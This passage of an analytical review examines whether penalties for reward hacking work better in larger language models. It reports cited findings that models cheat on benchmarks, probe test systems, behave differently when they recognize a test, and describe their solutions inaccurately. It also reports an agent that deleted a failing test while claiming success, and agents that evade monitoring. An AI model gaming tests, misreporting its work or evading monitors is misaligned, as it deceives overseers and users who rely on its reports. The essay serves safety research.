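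The largest recent test of instructions had a more encouraging result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A prompt that listed prohibited behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

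Even so, eight models passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and the instructions increased cheating in four. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches for published solutions towards probing the systems that ran the test. Unlike a penalty, an instruction does not change the model's parameters, but Ward and colleagues' policy shifted in a similar way under a penalty.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and awareness of tests

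A model might also cheat less because it recognizes a test. The clearest recent evidence concerns Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. Two days later, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described tests with HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs made up of honeypots, which are tasks with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model.

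Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most environments but cheated often in two, so a benchmark with a different mix of environments could give a quite different average. The same two models tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's scenarios, so the threefold difference on HoneyBench does not hold for every test.

The hack rate on HoneyBench was low, but a reviewer who relied on Fable's descriptions of its solutions would have recorded an even lower one. When peralice skimmed the runs that the grader had marked as cheating, they looked like grading errors because Fable had described legitimate solutions. A closer look showed that the numbers in its code differed slightly from those in its descriptions, enough to change what the solutions did. The penalty experiments also produced hidden hacks, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a penalty caused the ones here.

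For comparison, peralice gave Fable 5.2 a coding task from TerminalBench 4.0. The task's scoring had known flaws, but it was not a honeypot. Fable had to speed up a program, and peralice raised the target to make it harder to reach. Fable moved an unusual amount of work outside the timed part of the program and tailored some improvements to the test data. It seemed to exploit weak graders and overstate its results about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The large improvement on HoneyBench may therefore apply more to recognizable traps than to ordinary scoring flaws.

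In one honeypot where Fable cheated, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheating with the original prompt | Cheating with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated 40% less often than Fable 5.1 with the original prompt, and 87% less often with the added line saying that the environment is a benchmark. Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6 also grew when the prompt changed, but that change was an instruction not to hack, which a model should follow. Saying that the environment is a benchmark should make no difference to a model that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

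Another explanation is that Fable took the line's mention of measuring "agent behaviour" as a hint that its conduct matters as well as its score. If so, it might respond the same way to a similar sentence that did not mention a benchmark. The test used only one environment, and peralice chose this line because it seemed the most telling of several changes from an earlier study. The author calls the work "very tentative" and dropped an earlier title that described the model as paranoid.

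Anthropic's measurements suggest that models' awareness of tests is increasing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Anthropic used interpretability tools to read the model's internal states during automated audits, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

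A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose that in a share a of runs with the original prompt, Fable 5.2 recognizes the honeypot unaided and then cheats at the 7% rate seen with the added line. If c is its cheating rate in the other runs, the overall rate is

34% = a × 7% + (1 − a) × c

Fable 5.2's cheating rate when it does not suspect a test, c, is 34% if it never recognizes the test. If it recognizes the test in 43% of runs, the share from Anthropic's audits, c is about 54%, close to Fable 5.1's 57%. Nearly all of the difference between the two releases on the original prompt would then come from test awareness. The audits involved other tasks, so the 43% may not apply to this honeypot, but the published figures do not rule this explanation out.

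Awareness of being tested can also increase hacking. Snorkel AI's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) explains why the company tightened a coding benchmark that allows internet access. Fewer than 1% of trials in the initial results showed signs of reward hacking, but Claude Fable 5 recognized that one task seemed to match an existing change to Immich, an open-source program, and decided to check whether it could find the real version online. Rogero describes a similar case in which Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was taking and tried to decode the answers, succeeding in two runs and failing in sixteen. A model that recognizes a test may therefore avoid an obvious trap in one benchmark and look for the published answers in another.

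### Why no single cause can explain the falling rates

Test awareness is only one of the things that change between releases. A more capable model solves more tasks honestly, which reduces its need to cheat. Suppose a model cheats only when it cannot solve a task, and never when it recognizes a test. If it solves a share s of tasks honestly, recognizes a test in a share a of runs, and otherwise cheats in a share c of the tasks it cannot solve, its hack rate is

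hack rate = (1 − a) × (1 − s) × c

In an invented example, an older model solves 40% of tasks, never recognizes a test, and has a 60% likelihood of cheating when it is stuck and unaware of a test (c). It would cheat in 36% of runs. A newer model with the same c that solves 60% of tasks and recognizes 30% of the tests would cheat in about 17%, less than half the older model's rate. Real models are more complicated, but peralice's decision to raise the target on the TerminalBench task addresses the same difficulty.

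Capabilities do change between releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports improvements over Opus 5 in coding, agentic and computer-use tasks, mathematical and scientific reasoning, and long professional tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes gains in coding, reasoning and vision, output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1's, and a lower price. Fable 5.2 was released ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

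The successor's speed and price are weak evidence that Anthropic did not simply make Fable bigger, since a larger model normally takes more computation per token. Better hardware or software could make a larger model faster and cheaper, though. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish their models' parameter counts, so nobody outside the companies can plot hack rates against scale, as Howe and colleagues did for attack success and Beigi and colleagues did for hacking in small policies.

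The role of penalties is equally hard to determine. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the newest system card's general account of training does not differ meaningfully from earlier ones. That account therefore cannot explain why Fable 5.2 cheats less than Fable 5.1. The card also covers reward hacking during training and impossible tasks, but measuring how often a model hacks does not show which countermeasure reduced the rate. Developers can fix flawed training environments, remove hacked examples from the data, add instructions or inoculation prompts, and penalize flagged outputs, all for the same release.

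Whether the lower rate of reward hacking would persist in future models may depend on how Anthropic achieved it. If Anthropic repaired its training environments, the improvement might last only as long as the repairs kept up with more capable policies. If it used penalties, the improvement would depend more on what the monitor could detect. A lower rate in a test could result from either method, or from the model having learned to recognize honeypots.

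Data from real use avoids some of these problems, because users' sessions are not tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on 8,600 coding sessions that the research organisation Transluce examined. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent said it had finished converting a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. These rates are not directly comparable with benchmark rates, because Transluce counted particular kinds of misconduct and most real tasks do not contain a deliberate trap. Repeating the measurement with successive models on similar work could show whether the improvement in tests extends to ordinary use.

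To find out whether a penalty caused an improvement, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it, keeping the data, environments and amount of training the same. Testing whether the penalty works better at larger scale would require repeating that comparison at a second model size, for a total of four training runs, plus any repeats to measure chance variation. A series of releases provides only one model at each step, and the other conditions change between releases too.

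## Where the two kinds of training agree and where they differ

Nobody seems to have published such a four-run comparison, so predictions about how hack penalties will work in larger models rely on the penalties' similarity to adversarial training. How similar they are depends on who searches for exploits, how reliable the labels are, what information the training signal provides, how many kinds of exploit the corrections cover, and what the model learns from those corrections.

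### Who searches for exploits

Howe and colleagues could enlarge a classifier without strengthening the attack on it, but a larger penalized policy may also find more exploits. This difference in how exploits are found is the strongest argument against applying the adversarial training results to penalties for reward hacking, and it is consistent with the programming experiments in which larger policies hacked more.

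The best evidence on the other side comes from Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They reconstructed 32 real regulations as they stood before institutions closed known loopholes, then rewarded models for doing well in a simulation of each. In one simulation, a model that had to find cheap travel learned to book connecting flights and skip the last leg. After each round, the program wrote a rule against any loophole the model had used and added it to the prompt. Plans that broke one of these rules received no reward.

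A policy with 4 billion parameters found 51.9% of the known loopholes, and one with 9 billion found 51.6%. More than doubling the size made no visible difference. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the measure counts only loopholes that regulators had already closed, so it would miss any others that only the larger policy found.

Capability is also not the only thing that determines what a policy finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a policy on mathematics problems with a language model's verdict as the only reward. The judge accepted some worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". To predict which of these the policy would exploit first, they calculated each one's exposure before training:

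exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs that use the exploit × chance that the judge accepts it

Suppose, with invented rates, that the policy produces 256 outputs per step. An exploit that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 2.3, so the policy should exploit the first one sooner. In all 12 of the main runs in which the policy learned an exploit, it began with the one with the highest exposure. The exploit that fooled the judge most often came first in only six of those runs.

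The same reasoning should apply to hacks that a monitor misses, since training can reinforce a hack only after the policy has produced it. A larger policy may therefore be no more likely than a smaller one to find such hacks if it rarely hacks at the start of training, which developers can partly control. For example, Khalifa and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy whose supervised training data contained no hacked examples. It hardly hacked, even without a penalty, and its true reward levelled off at about 0.78.

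But Lyu and colleagues used a single policy of 1.5 billion parameters, which produced the exploits so rarely that they had to plant them in its training data. They warn that larger policies may find exploits outside the 14 families they looked for. When they blocked the exploit that had originally won, in two repeated runs, another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had.

### How reliable the labels are

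In adversarial training, a spam email with junk text added keeps its correct label, but a monitor used to penalize reward hacking can mistake a hack for honest work. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such mistakes by training models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals and deliberately introducing errors into the program that checked the answers. When the program rejected some correct answers or made random errors, training took longer but reached a similar final accuracy.

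Consistently accepting wrong answers did more damage. In one experiment the program accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The policy began its answers with that word, and its accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code with invented results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

Under a hack penalty, a missed hack is like an accepted wrong answer, and a false alarm is like a rejected correct one. Missed hacks are therefore likely to be the more harmful error if they follow a pattern. A monitor's overall accuracy combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show this difference. Egashira and colleagues found that one set of errors ruined training, while a similar set with a higher error rate only limited progress. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and likewise concluded that the structure of the errors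 matters more than their rate. They add that a checker's errors shift as the policy improves.

Wong and colleagues saw such a shift in their coding experiments. Without a monitor, the policy added an explanation after the code in 5% of its hacks. With a language model as the judge, it did so in 29%, and the hacks with explanations were slightly more likely to fool the judge.

Adversarial training's record may carry over to penalties for reward hacking because the label can be almost exact, as in the arithmetic puzzle, and because developers can enlarge the monitor along with the policy. Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges lost less accuracy during training.

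The choice of monitor can greatly affect how often a policy cheats, even when the policy's size stays the same. Jiang and colleagues continued some of their penalized runs to 360 steps. Over the last 100 steps, policies trained with the team's own monitor cheated in 0.0% of attempts, compared with 50.9% for policies trained with a competing monitor and the same size of penalty. A developer who enlarged a policy and replaced its monitor at the same time could easily credit an improvement to the wrong change.

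### What the training signal conveys

In adversarial training, every attacked input comes with the right answer, while a penalty only makes one output less likely. For a classifier with two labels, the difference hardly matters, because penalizing a spam filter for labeling an email legitimate also trains it to label that email spam. A policy that writes programs has countless alternatives to a penalized output, and many of them are other hacks.

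Even so, penalties can teach a model a lot without showing it the right answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems by penalizing wrong answers without rewarding right ones. On one standard benchmark, this raised the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at the first attempt from 63.2% to 75.7%. Ordinary group relative policy optimization, which also rewards correct answers, reached 76.3%. This is the best evidence that the lack of a right answer in penalties need not prevent transfer.

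The method worked because the model already gave reasonable probabilities to better answers. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from a score. A penalty lowers the score of the token the model chose and raises the score of every other token by an amount proportional to

probability of the other token × probability of the penalized token

When a penalty makes one response less likely, the alternatives that were already most likely gain the most probability. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the checker rejected every kind of wrong answer, so probability moved towards right answers. If a monitor misses some kinds of reward hacking, probability may move towards those instead.

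In a simplified, invented example that treats each whole output as a single token, a policy produces a flagged hack 50% of the time, an unflagged hack 30% and an honest solution 20%. If penalties eliminated the flagged hack and the other two kept their proportions, the policy would hack 60% of the time and work honestly 40%. The actual update would favour the unflagged hack even more, because it raises the score of the more likely alternative by a larger amount. If the honest solution had started at 30% and the unflagged hack at 20%, the same penalty would favour honest work.

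The risk that penalties will strengthen unflagged hacks can grow late in training. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), which deals with mathematical reasoning, shows that penalizing any option other than the most likely one can push probability towards the most likely one. The same arithmetic would apply to a policy whose most likely output had become an unflagged hack. Penalizing its few remaining flagged hacks could then make that unflagged hack even more likely.

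When a penalty discourages a hack, a larger model is more likely to have an honest solution as its next choice, unless its problems are also harder. This is a reason to expect penalties to work better in larger models.

Training a model to imitate correct answers can also reduce its ability to do ordinary tasks. *PIPETTE* (2026), which deals with prompt injection, compares two ways of training agents on recorded attacks. Before training, an agent based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks. It completed 15.5% after supervised training on one set of attacks and 29.9% after reinforcement learning on the same set. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model also kept more of its ability with reinforcement learning. These results concern lost ability, not resistance to attacks, but they suggest that imitating correct answers is not always the safer choice.

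### How many kinds of exploit the corrections cover

Adversarial training searches for new attacks in every round, but a monitor usually checks for a list of hacks that developers already know about, so it can miss new hacks that the policy is using. This is a serious objection to using adversarial training's scaling record to predict how well penalties will work, although developers can update the list during training, as Baldo and colleagues did.

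Adding rules as loopholes appear may not be enough. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of their simulated regulations and added a rule for each new loophole. The policy usually reached its best score early but kept finding loopholes until the end. When they multiplied the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 in a separate experiment, the policy took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the known ones. This fits the inequality for when a hack is worthwhile, since a larger deduction has no effect on a hack that never triggers it.

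The difference from adversarial training is smaller than it seems, however, because the spam filter's new attacks were all short pieces of junk text at the end of an email. Each round added examples but no new kind of exploit. *PIPETTE* reports that models trained on larger sets of attacks, or on attacks that succeeded more often, were not reliably more robust, probably because the sets lacked distinct strategies. It is uncertain whether a short list of exploits would at least protect a large policy against close variants, since the larger classifiers coped with slightly altered attacks but the patched Go programs did not.

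### What the model learns from a correction

A model penalized for rewriting tests could learn not to tamper with grading at all, or only to avoid the edits that the monitor flags. The rewards alone do not determine which a larger model will learn.

Some experiments suggest that different kinds of hacking have something in common, in which case correcting one kind could also reduce others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports that a model trained to exploit the scoring of code also became more sycophantic, although its training never rewarded sycophancy. A detector trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits on others. In some of the small tasks of Ward and colleagues, gradient routing removed hacks that the monitor had never flagged, but a penalty based on the same monitor did not. Whatever the hacks share may therefore be easier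 to delete from a model than to suppress with a penalty.

Other results point to a narrower lesson. In two of Liu and colleagues' long runs, on drug patents and credit cards, the policy adapted its plans to the wording of the new rules while keeping the underlying exploit. It had the rules in its prompt, which gave it more information about what was forbidden than a penalty would. When asked to review the loopholes they had found, policies recognized only 37% as exploitative on average. A policy is unlikely to apply a general rule against exploits to a loophole it does not recognize as an exploit.

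Adversarial training can also teach a model the form of an attack instead of a principle. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) describes models that read a text and then choose an option, some of them adversarially trained on one family of attacks. In several families, the attacker inserts a sentence that names an option. Training on one of these protected the model against the others almost as well as against the one it had seen. Training on random character changes reduced the success of inserted-sentence attacks by only 5.8 percentage points. Attacks on descriptions were less similar, and training on any single family changed their success rate by at most 0.6 points.

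None of these experiments compares how far a penalty generalizes in small and large policies. Larger classifiers did generalize further, but their training did not reward them for generalizing narrowly. A policy that learns exactly which hacks the monitor misses can keep earning reward from them. Greater understanding could therefore lead a larger policy either to stop hacking or to hack more selectively.

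### A worked example of coverage

Sample efficiency can improve with scale while the monitor's coverage gets worse. As an invented example, suppose a small policy finds four hack families and the monitor covers three, while a large policy finds twelve and the monitor covers eight. The small policy needs 100 flagged outputs to unlearn each covered family and the large one needs 20, but the monitor misses one of the small policy's families and four of the large one's.

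| | Small policy | Large policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hack families found | 4 | 12 |
| Families the monitor covers | 3 | 8 |
| Flagged outputs needed per covered family | 100 | 20 |
| Flagged outputs needed in total | 300 | 160 |
| Families left if the lesson never spreads | 1 | 4 |
| Families left if the large policy also gives up 90% of uncovered families | 1 | 0.4 on average |

The large policy stops all of its covered hacks after 160 corrections, while the small one needs 300, even though the large policy has more than twice as many covered families. But the large policy still has four families of hacks that the monitor doesn't cover, and the small one has only one. A developer who looked only at the monitor's flags would miss these and conclude that the penalty works better at the larger size. The monitor would have to cover eleven of the large policy's twelve families to leave just one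 uncovered.

The result reverses if the large policy also generalizes well. Let t be the share of uncovered families that it gives up without any penalty for them, and assume that the small policy gives up none. The large policy then has fewer families left on average when

4 × (1 − t) < 1

so t must be above 75%. Giving up half of the uncovered families would not be enough, and giving up three of the four would only produce a tie. At 90%, the large policy has 0.4 families left on average and is better by both measures. If the small policy gives up its uncovered family 40% of the time, the threshold for the large one rises to 85%.

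This more hopeful case has some theoretical support. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training with a checker that accepts some wrong answers. It finds that a correction covering only some of those answers can still work against hacking when the updates for the covered and uncovered answers point in compatible directions. The analysis does not show how often this would happen in a large policy, or whether size makes it more likely.

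The large policy's twelve families are also an assumption. If the large policy found the same four families as the small one, with the same three covered, it would need only 60 flagged outputs instead of 300, and both policies would have one family uncovered. The equal search results at 4 and 9 billion parameters make this possibility hard to dismiss. A developer would want to know how the number of hack families changes with policy size before relying on sample efficiency.

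The number of remaining families is a better measure of the work left than of how often a policy hacks. A developer who patches one family at a time will have to find and fix four in the large policy and one in the small. But a single uncovered family is enough for a policy to hack often, as Ward and colleagues' policy did by deleting the number check.

### Whether the three claims carry over

Adversarial training's scaling record is most likely to carry over to penalties for reward hacking when the monitor catches every important kind of hack and the policy often finds honest solutions. Then a penalty works much like a corrected label, and a larger policy should need fewer corrections, provided it doesn't start out hacking more. The record is least likely to carry over for hacks the monitor misses, because training rewards them.

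Comparisons between released models do little to show how scale affects reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in language model evaluation, declines to infer a general effect of scale from the models' different hacking rates. The conclusions below therefore rest on the training experiments.

| Claim about larger policies | Does the adversarial-training result transfer? | Main reason |
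|---|---|---|
| They need fewer flagged outputs | Supported, but only by analogy and for hacks the monitor reliably catches | Larger classifiers needed fewer examples, partly because many started out more robust. No experiment has counted the flagged outputs needed at several policy sizes. |
| They end with a lower hacking rate | Untested | The classifier experiments did not settle whether final failure rates differ by size, and penalty experiments have not compared final rates across sizes. |
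| They gain wider protection | Doubtful, especially for hacks unlike the flagged ones | Larger classifiers resisted slightly altered attacks, but no size reliably resisted junk text at the front of the prompt. A penalized policy can also earn reward by moving to an unflagged hack. |
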